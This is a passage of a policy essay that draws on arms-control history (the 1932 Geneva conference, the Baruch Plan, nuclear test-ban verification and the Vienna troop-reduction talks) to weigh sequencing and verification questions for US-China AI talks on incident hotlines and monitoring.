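Talks that leave out limits on AI waste time if they replace talks about limits, but there is little sign of that so far. Trump opposes strong regulation, so the alternative to the present dialogue was probably no dialogue. The dialogue began quickly because neither government insisted on settling something else first. Friedman recommended starting with hotlines and notices for much the same reason, and even MIRI's illustrative path to a halt begins with modest promises and secure communication lines between officials.

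The same lack of conditions lets the talks drift. Two months after the presidents agreed on an incident channel, the public still did not know what would count as an incident. The presidents next meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs and a trade truce to settle. If the dialogue advances only when they meet, the two governments could easily spend most of 2027 on definitions. Leaders might also point to the talks as proof that they were dealing with the danger, and feel less pressure to do anything harder.

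Trust is also unlikely to grow just because officials meet. A hotline gives each side some evidence about the other if an American laboratory reports an embarrassing accident promptly and China doesn't exploit it, or the reverse. Comparing general testing practices provides much less evidence, since either side can describe excellent procedures and not follow them. Joint tests of monitoring equipment would provide more, because engineers from both countries could see the results themselves.

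The talks therefore seem worth having, but they are a poor reason to postpone anything else. Governments can pay for verification research and regulate their own companies while diplomats work out the incident channel. In Miami the presidents could name the officials who will answer the hotline, set a date for a practice alert and ask their engineers to plan a first joint test. These steps would not weaken either country's position in the race, so refusing even these would suggest that the dialogue is mainly for show.

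## Security or disarmament first: Geneva 1932 and the Baruch Plan

The American and Chinese governments have not yet discussed giving anything up, so they haven't had to decide who would go first. European governments argued about that question for about fifteen years after the First World War without settling it. The United States and the Soviet Union then had much the same argument about the atomic bomb.

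### France, Britain and Germany

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, military aircraft and heavy artillery. The victors described these limits as a first step towards general disarmament, so Germany could later ask why other countries had not disarmed too. France had the strongest army in Europe, but only about 40 million people to Germany's 60 million or more. At the peace conference, France had dropped its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany, and the United States and Britain had promised in return to help the French against another attack. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it.

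French governments therefore wanted a reliable promise of military help before they cut their army. After the cuts, they would have little left to bargain with, and Germany could rearm faster than France. British governments tended to think that arms races caused wars, as many people believed one had in 1914, and that cuts would make France safer too. They also disliked promising to fight for distant borders, and they waited for French cuts while the French waited for a British commitment.

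The League of Nations nearly resolved this dispute in 1924 with the Geneva Protocol. A state that went to war instead of accepting arbitration would count as the aggressor, and League members would have to help its victim. The protocol would take effect only when a conference planned for June 1925 had agreed on a plan to reduce arms, so France's guarantee and the arms cuts depended on each other. Britain's Labour government helped write the protocol but soon lost power, and its Conservative successor rejected the text in March 1925. The Conservatives worried that the Royal Navy might have to enforce a blockade against American ships, and the dominions did not want to fight over European borders. The protocol failed because Britain was unwilling to give so broad a guarantee, even with disarmament tied to it.

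Later that year Britain and Italy did guarantee Germany's borders with France and Belgium, but not its border with Poland, a French ally. Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, although the German army was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, a League commission spent five years drafting a disarmament treaty but left the numbers blank.

About 60 states met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference. André Tardieu, who led the French delegation, proposed that states put their bombers, largest warships and heavy artillery at the League's disposal. Britain preferred to ban the weapons most useful for attack, but experts spent months disagreeing about which those were. In June President Hoover suggested cutting most arms by about a third, but offered France no new security guarantee. Germany wanted equality, which meant that the others should disarm to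 its level or let it rearm towards theirs. It walked out that summer and returned in December, after the other powers recognised its equal rights within a system that would provide security for all nations. This formula combined Germany's demand for equality with France's demand for security, but left open which would come first.

Hitler took office seven weeks later. In March 1933 Britain proposed that France and Germany each have an army of 200,000 men in Europe, but France wanted proof that inspection worked before it gave up heavy weapons. By October Britain and the United States had accepted a trial period of about four years. Germany left the conference and the League on the day the British foreign secretary presented this plan. In 1934 France refused to negotiate further over German rearmament, and in 1935 Hitler introduced conscription.

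Hitler was going to rearm whatever France offered, so the trial period did not cause the failure. The earlier years are harder to judge. In April 1932 the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, told British and American leaders that Germany would accept fairly modest changes, such as shorter terms of service for its soldiers. Tardieu was fighting an election and did not return to Geneva to discuss them, and Brüning lost office a month later. Historians disagree about whether France could have accepted such terms. If it could, the argument over whether security or disarmament came first took up the years when Germany had a government worth bargaining with.

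### An international owner for atomic energy

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its first plan for controlling them came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The consultants doubted that a ban with inspections would work, because much of the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. If a government seized a plant, other countries would know at once. The consultants thought that government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

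The consultants' first draft had almost nothing on how to move from an American monopoly to international control. As Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, members of Acheson's committee insisted on stages. The US Army had discharged almost 7 million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on the committee, argued that if the United States gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. The consultants feared that a timetable would signal distrust, but they added a general section on stages because someone else would have written it if they had refused.

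*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first stage of the transition, in which an international authority would take control of uranium supplies, and left governments to negotiate the rest. It assured Americans that the existing plants would stay on US soil during the transition, so the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. Acheson's covering letter added that the country need not stop making bombs when the authority began work. Soviet leaders could read both statements, since the US government published the report in March.

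### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought the consultants had designed only a warning system, so he added punishments. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the authority, and said that no country should be able to veto the penalty. A government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

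Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues opposed the punishments as unworkable. The final penalty against a great power was war, and abolishing the veto would not make other countries more willing to fight. The United States had wanted the veto in the UN Charter so that nobody could send American troops to war without its consent. The Soviet Union, usually outvoted in the UN, regarded the veto as a condition of its membership. In 1947 it suggested letting a control commission make some inspection decisions by majority vote. This might have separated routine inspections from the question of war, but the Americans did not explore the idea.

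Baruch was much vaguer about when the United States would give up its bombs. He said it would stop making them and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was in effective operation and punishments were in place, but he gave no date and no test of what "effective" meant.

### Gromyko's reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first sign a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. According to *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a memoir by Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, states would destroy their bombs within three months of ratification and would have six months to pass laws punishing violations. Each government would thus police itself while a committee discussed international controls.

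The Dutch delegate objected that bans alone had failed before. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet the major states had continued to research these weapons and keep large stocks of them. Gromyko answered in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that inspection could not guarantee peace.

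The table shows what each government would have held as either plan went forward. The order of the intended handovers in the American plan follows Goldschmidt's account. The Soviet Union would have kept its larger army throughout.

| Point in the plan | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1946, before any treaty | About half a dozen bombs, all the large plants, the know-how | A secret bomb programme, and secrecy about its mines and factories |
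| American order: authority takes control of uranium | All its bombs and plants, and perhaps still making more | No sole control of its uranium, and foreign surveyors on its territory |
| American order: authority takes over plants and nuclear material | Finished bombs and weapons laboratories | No bomb programme of its own |
| American order: last stage | No bombs, but more experience than anyone else | No bombs, and a share in the authority's knowledge |
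| Soviet order: three months after ratification | No bombs, but its plants, know-how and the material from the bombs | A promise not to build bombs, which nobody could check |
| Soviet order: controls, if governments later agreed on them | Plants open to inspectors | Plants open to inspectors, on terms it had accepted |

Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had broken down at that point, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than before. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army within months and could not have known whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Each side could reasonably reject the other's plan without intending to cheat.

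The side that holds the weapons usually wants controls before disarmament, and the side without them wants the reverse. In 1933 France, which had the stronger army, wanted a trial of inspection first, while Germany wanted equality at once. In 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm.

Negotiators could have mixed the two orders. The United States might have stopped making bombs when the uranium survey began, then dismantled half its stockpile when the authority took over the first plants. One private conversation suggests that this would have failed. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Lindsay concluded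 that a halt in bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. But that was only his inference, and Washington never made the offer.

### What Stalin and Molotov wrote

In the same month, a scientist in the Soviet delegation warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov (1946), reached a similar view. In *Cable No. 198*, he told Stalin that the American press was attacking the Soviet plan for omitting international control, and he proposed adding a permanent system with inspectors.

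Stalin agreed two days later. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), he wrote that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that inspection of conventional forces should end once states had made their cuts, because further inspection would not benefit the Soviet Union. He also suggested adopting the American proposal on inspection and calling the combined text a Russian-American one.

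The cables show that Stalin would accept inspection in principle and that public criticism could move the Soviet position, but they are mostly about how the proposal would look. Neither contains details of what inspectors could see or an offer to let control come before the ban. The historian David Holloway warns in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the attention Stalin and Molotov gave to the talks does not mean they wanted an agreement. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either.

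The commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The first Soviet reactor had started up a few days earlier.

### The inspection offer of 1947

In June 1947 Gromyko turned Stalin's principle into a plan. An international commission would periodically inspect every country's uranium mines and atomic plants, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. It would not own or run anything, and its inspectors could not stay permanently. Goldschmidt wrote home that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

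But the ban still had to be in force before governments could conclude the inspection treaty. Western delegates hardly discussed the plan and rejected it in April 1948. Goldschmidt, who had helped to draft the rejection, later wondered whether they had missed a chance. The inspections would have covered more than those under the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty years later. He did not think either power would have renounced the bomb, but thought that serious talks on inspection might have led to a treaty that left only those two with bombs, in small numbers. He also thought it possible that Moscow could safely offer inspections because its demand for the ban first guaranteed a refusal.

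That condition changed in the autumn of 1948, when the Soviet Union said that the ban and the controls could take effect at the same time. The Western majority still wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants, and the Soviet Union still refused, so the order was not the only obstacle to a treaty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Even after that, nobody had spelled out the stages in detail, according to an American paper in the State Department archives.

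### Agreement on stages

By 1954 the United States and the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and were developing hydrogen bombs. On 30 September the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, accepted a British and French proposal to disarm in stages. In the first stage, lasting six months or a year, states would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces. In the second, they would make the other half and ban atomic weapons. Vyshinsky told a United Nations committee on 25 October that the Soviet Union no longer insisted on dealing with conventional and atomic weapons at the same time.

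This was a real concession, since the Soviet Union was offering to cut the forces in which it was strongest before the Americans gave up any bombs. But the two sides still disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first within each stage. Western governments wanted inspectors in position before any cuts began. Vyshinsky proposed a temporary commission that would be set up while the first cuts were under way and would have no right to inspect on the spot. A permanent body would follow for the second stage. Although the Soviet Union had the larger army, it did not ask for control first. It wanted to keep its territory secret as well as keep its weapons, and inspectors would have ended that secrecy even if nobody disarmed.

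The Soviet position wavered that winter, and in February Moscow went back to demanding the immediate destruction of all atomic stocks. Then, on 10 May 1955, it accepted the main Western figures for the size of armies, the Western timing for the atomic ban and a single control body. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it looked too good to be true. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, list the differences that remained:

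| Question | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| When must inspectors be in place? | Before each stage | As each stage begins |
| When does the next stage start? | When the control body reports that it can | On a fixed date, 6 to 12 months later |
| What may inspectors see? | Whatever they need to do their job | Sites on an agreed list |

It seems negotiators could have compromised on these differences. The first might have needed only a few months' delay, and the second a fixed date that the control body could postpone once. The third was harder, because a cheating state would leave its secret factory off the list.

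The Soviet Union also admitted in its proposal that a state could now hide atomic weapons, or the material for them, where no inspector would find them. This undermined both sides' plans. Goldschmidt argues that the United States had so few bombs in 1946 that it could not have kept back a significant number unnoticed. After nine years of argument about the proper order, the most important part of the agreement had become much harder to verify.

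At a summit in Geneva that July, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's photographic aircraft. The Western leaders did not return to the terms their delegates had been pressing in the spring. On 6 September the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before the summit, and called for more research on inspection.

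### Why the talks failed

The incompatibility of the two orders is the simplest explanation for the failure to agree, but it fits the summer of 1946, when either plan would have exposed one side at its first step, much better than it fits what followed. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a prior ban in 1948, accepted stages in 1954 and took over most of the Western timetable in 1955, but none of these moves produced a treaty. Each time, the governments still disagreed about how much inspectors could see and do.

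The other explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb and Washington was determined to keep its advantage. The crash programme, Sobolev's remark and Gromyko's recollection are strong but not conclusive evidence of Stalin's determination. Nothing in the published cables suggests that he would have stopped the programme for any American offer, but they cannot rule this out, because nobody made such an offer. If Baruch had named a date for destroying the American bombs, Stalin would have had to accept it or find another reason to refuse.

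The evidence about Washington is more mixed. Acheson and Lilienthal assumed that the monopoly would soon end and were willing to trade it for a safer world, but other officials wanted to keep it as long as they could. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini within weeks of Baruch's speech, and Congress then forbade sharing even industrial atomic information until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. By one account that Wu cites, American forces had shrunk so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the country "naked". If so, the United States had a reason to leave open the date for giving up its bombs.

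Stassen's reservation looks worse for the United States because it came after Moscow had accepted much of what the West had asked for, which suggests that the earlier conditions were excuses. But the hidden weapons were a real problem, and Washington had never formally approved the British and French compromise on timing that Moscow accepted. Washington and Moscow had probably both come to prefer keeping their arsenals to any treaty that depended on finding every bomb. The Soviet proposal of May 1955 also included a ban on nuclear tests, which would not have required finding hidden bombs.

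## Verification first: the nuclear test ban

A ban on nuclear tests looked easier to check than a ban on nuclear weapons, because a state can hide a bomb, but an explosion sends out signals that other countries can detect. The public also pressed for a ban. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill.

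The two governments at first disagreed about the order much as they had before. The Soviet Union wanted all testing to stop before anyone set up a control system, while the United States wanted the controls first (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). In 1957 the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to allow control posts on its territory before it signed a treaty. It also accepted a British suggestion that technical experts study how to monitor a ban.

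### The Conference of Experts

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed a meeting of experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow once the experts had agreed, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

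The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account from the CIA's files, Scoville says the Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They gave up when the Western delegates refused, and later made a larger concession by agreeing that aircraft carrying foreign observers could sometimes collect air samples over Soviet territory.

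Tests in the air and the oceans were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were much harder because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. The experts hoped to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. But background noise can hide the first movement of a weak signal, so identifying smaller explosions requires closer stations.

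The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record each event clearly. They calculated that this would require about 650 stations worldwide for explosions of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The Soviet experts proposed about 100. William Penney, who led the British experts, suggested 160 to 170 stations and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Both sides accepted his suggestion.

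The system would still leave between 20 and 100 ambiguous events a year for inspectors to visit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts thought an inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time. The West wanted inspectors to visit every unidentified event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with each member holding a veto. The conference had agreed on the equipment but had not settled when inspectors could go in. It had also based its estimates for underground tests on a single nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

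### The moratorium and the new data

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. He would extend the halt only if the parties were installing a control system and making progress on other arms control. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through as many tests as they could. From early November none of them tested, although no inspectors were checking.

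The last American tests included several underground explosions, which produced new seismic data. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the experts' system could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide, not 20 to 100, looked like five-kiloton explosions.

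Soon afterwards Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how a state might hide a test by exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity. The shock would be weaker by the time it reached the walls, so the rock would spring back instead of cracking, and much less energy would travel outwards. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

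The Soviet delegates refused to consider the new seismic data, saying the Americans had used the wrong instruments. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money finding ways to evade it. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, helped present the theory of decoupling in Geneva, so the theory was not just a trick by the treaty's opponents.

To get round the problem, the United States proposed a treaty in February 1960 that would leave out underground tests with seismic signals below magnitude 4.75, which American scientists thought equivalent to about 20 kilotons. It would also allow about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and joint research on smaller explosions, but it wanted a moratorium on smaller tests in the meantime and did not agree to a number of inspections. In May it shot down an American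 U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit, which might have narrowed these differences, collapsed.

The moratorium lasted until 31 August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It did so the next day, and in October it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. It had clearly been preparing for some time, whereas the US government had not even let its laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like preparation. An American panel concluded that the Soviet Union had done much of the research for its new tests during the moratorium.

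The moratorium stopped testing for almost three years while negotiators failed to agree on how to verify a ban. Critics could reasonably conclude that this unverified promise had given the Soviet Union a head start, but control posts would not have prevented one, because seismometers detect explosions, not research or preparations for a test.

### Seven inspections or three

In 1961 the United States was still asking for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which was offering three. The Soviet Union then withdrew its offer, saying that each country could monitor a ban from outside. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 it again offered two or three, while President Kennedy asked for eight to ten. By early 1963, according to Daley, the United States had come down to seven. By coincidence, the two sides were also stuck at seven against three on the number of automatic seismic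 stations, or "black boxes", to be allowed on Soviet territory.

American scientists had earlier estimated that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year of magnitude 4.75 or more, but newer records led them to lower this to about 40. They expected to be unable to identify 10 to 15 of the 40. For magnitude 4.0, which they thought equivalent to a two-kiloton test, the estimate fell from 600 earthquakes to about 170. The second row of the table assumes that the same share of these smaller earthquakes would be unidentifiable, which is probably optimistic.

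| Smallest event the treaty covers | Shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union | Ambiguous events a year | Share that 3 inspections would cover | Share that 7 inspections would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 4.75 (about 20 kilotons) | About 40 | 10–15 | 20–30% | 47–70% |
| Magnitude 4.0 (about 2 kilotons) | About 170 | 43–64 | 5–7% | 11–16% |

In 1960 the American negotiators thought that inspecting 30 percent of ambiguous events would deter cheating. By that standard, three inspections were almost enough for the larger events, but seven were far too few for the smaller ones. The treaty would now have covered both, because the United States had dropped the magnitude 4.75 threshold in 1962.

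The difference between three and seven inspections a year would still have mattered to a government planning several secret tests. If it carried out five small ones, inspectors would have up to a 30 percent chance of visiting at least one of the sites with three inspections, and almost 60 percent with seven. But a visit might not prove that a test had taken place. Scoville explains that the radioactive debris would stay deep in the rock, so inspectors would have to look for signs such as new mine shafts and might need to drill hundreds of feet. Even with scientists' estimates of these odds, a government would have to decide for itself what odds to accept.

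### The partial ban

Negotiators had known for years how to avoid the inspection problem. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Khrushchev refused because the United States could continue testing underground and in space. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that left out underground tests, but it wanted a moratorium on those tests until the parties agreed on controls. The West rejected that, and in August 1962 offered a partial ban with no moratorium.

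On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev stopped insisting on the moratorium. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban. They had brought a seismologist, but the Soviets said that all their own seismologists were away or unavailable. By 25 July the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not mention verification, because each government expected to detect such tests from outside the others' territory.

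The speed of these talks suggests that inspections had been a large part of the problem, but it does not prove it, because the governments also gave up much less by leaving out underground tests. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States continued an extensive programme of underground testing, and Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades, several countries together carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did little to restrain the superpowers' weapons development.

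The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had been the public's main worry. That probably made a comprehensive ban less urgent, and serious work on inspections stopped for a generation, apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s. A partial deal was still better than continued testing in the air, since the two sides showed little sign of agreeing on inspections soon.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

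The science improved quickly after 1963. Seismologists had noticed that earthquakes send much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions that send equally strong waves through its interior. Comparing the two kinds of wave was a far better way of telling earthquakes from explosions than looking for the first movement of the ground. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network designed in Geneva. Romney had estimated that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions, but the true number turned out to be about zero.

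The failed negotiations helped improve seismic monitoring. Annual American spending on basic seismology was about $0.7 million before 1960 and rose many times over after the panel that studied decoupling recommended a large research programme. But the greatest improvements came from monitoring real underground tests after the partial treaty. If governments had waited for reliable monitoring before signing anything, there would have been more fallout, and monitoring might not have improved any faster.

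In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. The group, which had no authority to negotiate a ban, designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tested it in large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. One design for the last trial had about 50 sites, less than a third as many as the 1958 plan, but could detect much weaker signals.

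When governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in January 1994, they could therefore start with methods that scientists from many countries had already tried, and they finished in under three years. The group made the negotiations easier, but they were possible only because the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing by 1992. If adequate monitoring had been enough, the treaty could have been reached roughly 25 years earlier.

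The test ban treaty still nearly failed over another demand about what should come first. India blocked the consensus that the Geneva conference required because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for giving up their weapons. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts how the UN General Assembly instead adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September 1996.

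### A treaty not yet in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty had 188 signatories in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). By February, 178 countries had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring system. Tonga has since ratified it too (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

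The monitoring system is already working, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. It can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size the experts aimed for in 1958. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, partly because opponents said small tests could escape detection. Inspections would help to answer that objection, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and countries such as the United States must still ratify it before that can happen.

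In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The monitoring system had recorded two tiny events there, 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO said they were far too small for it to determine their cause. China denies the accusation, and Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quotes its ambassador as saying that the system had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test.

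Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* gives an American estimate of about 2.75 for the magnitude. As a rough illustration, suppose that the rock at Lop Nur transmits shocks like the rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A formula that seismologists derived from much larger explosions there gives the following results:

| Assumed muffling | Size of explosion that would produce magnitude 2.75 |
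|---|---|
| None | About 5 tonnes |
| Tenfold, as the American panel thought likely in 1959 | About 54 tonnes |
| 300-fold, Latter's original maximum | About 1,600 tonnes |

The signal could therefore come from an earthquake, a small chemical explosion or a substantial nuclear one. In September 2026 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to NNSA (2026).

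President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia has made a similar threat and that the UN's disarmament chief fears a new arms race. The Arms Control Association recommends voluntary checks at former test sites, which some governments dismissed as premature in 2005. The United States and China may be moving in this direction. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a report that China suggested such visits and that the two countries have discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. Visits could begin before the treaty gets the nine ratifications it still needs, though a laboratory visit would not establish what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

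### Whether the standard kept moving

Daley takes the warning that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is adequate from a history by political scientist Nancy Gallagher. In her account, politicians decide what is adequate, and they can use real uncertainty to get the answer they want. On decoupling, for example, opponents of a ban could assume ideal rock and perfect secrecy, then treat any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable. Supporters could point out how hard it would be to dig an enormous cavity unnoticed. By 1965, American engineers had spent more than $3.2 million on a planned cavity for a test of just 100 tonnes and had not started building it.

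Much of the record supports Gallagher. In early 1963 the physicist Edward Teller told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would mean an unpoliced moratorium. That March, Romney testified that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200, although experiments had by then shown detection improving in other ways. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have approved a comprehensive ban even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections. Since 1996 the dispute has been about explosions far smaller than those that worried negotiators in 1958.

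Officials also considered who would be blamed if the talks failed. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the view that the United States would be "in a far better public relations position" if the talks broke down over controls than over its demand to link a test ban to other disarmament. But at the same meeting, a scientist who had led the American experts in Geneva explained that the new seismic data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. The officials apparently believed the new data, even if some also saw a political use for them.

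The first argument against Gallagher's account is that the science really was uncertain. In December 1961 the Americans exploded a three-kiloton bomb about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth from the signals at about 130 kilometres, so the Soviet Union's proposed rules would have classified it as an earthquake. A cautious senator could worry about that without having a hidden motive. The American government also reduced its demands over time, from inspecting every ambiguous event to about 20 a year and then to seven, while domestic opponents were demanding stricter verification.

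The Soviet Union had its own reasons to refuse more inspections. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites a secret American paper from 1963 that identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet concern, because inspectors might find targets for a nuclear attack. This was an American interpretation of Soviet motives, but the Soviet Union had told the UN something similar in 1959. That year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to protect. So even if seven inspections had satisfied every American opponent, Khrushchev might still have refused more than three.

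Starting with verification had both benefits and drawbacks. The Soviet Union had accepted control posts in principle in 1957, and the 1958 conference produced agreement on a specific network, with foreign observers on some flights, after years of unproductive disarmament talks. The conference also prompted the research that later made a comprehensive ban much easier to monitor. But the governments treated the experts' report as the basis for a treaty before they had agreed how much risk of cheating they would accept. When the estimates got worse in 1959, opponents could argue that the treaty no longer had a sound basis. If the two sides had first agreed to inspect, say, 30 percent of ambiguous events above a fixed size, the better estimates of 1962 would have reduced the number of inspections to three or four, close to what Khrushchev was willing to allow.

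## Data and confidence-building first: troop talks in Europe

Intelligence agencies never found a way to count soldiers from a distance, although seismologists eventually learned to tell a bomb from an earthquake thousands of kilometres away. This became a serious problem in the 1970s, when NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began negotiating about their armies in Europe. In one set of talks, the West wanted both sides to agree on how many troops each had before anyone made cuts. In another, governments started with notices and observers and left cuts for later.

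### Counting soldiers in Vienna

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna in October 1973. They covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. Neither alliance began with much hope of a treaty. Brady explains in *Negotiating European Security* (1981) that the Nixon administration wanted an argument against senators who were pressing it to bring troops home. During negotiations, it could say that it should trade those troops for Soviet cuts. The Soviet Union agreed to the talks to get a conference on security and cooperation in Europe, which it wanted more.

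The West proposed that each alliance cut its ground troops to 700,000. It estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000 in the area and NATO 777,000, so the East would have to cut more. The East replied that the two sides were already equal and should each cut about 17 percent. It gave no figures for its own forces until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops, over 150,000 fewer than Western estimates at the time.

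To reach the ceiling of 700,000 troops, the Warsaw Pact had to remove 105,000 by Eastern figures or more than 260,000 by Western estimates. If the West was right and the Pact removed only 105,000, it would still have about 855,000 soldiers facing NATO's 700,000, under a treaty meant to make the two sides equal. The West therefore insisted on agreed figures before it signed anything, which the East called a delaying tactic. In 1978 the East accepted the ceiling, but only if the West accepted its figures.

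Part of the gap may have come from different counting rules. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people who did what it regarded as army jobs. To check this, the West asked for figures for each division. The East refused, saying that the West just wanted to learn how Eastern forces were organised.

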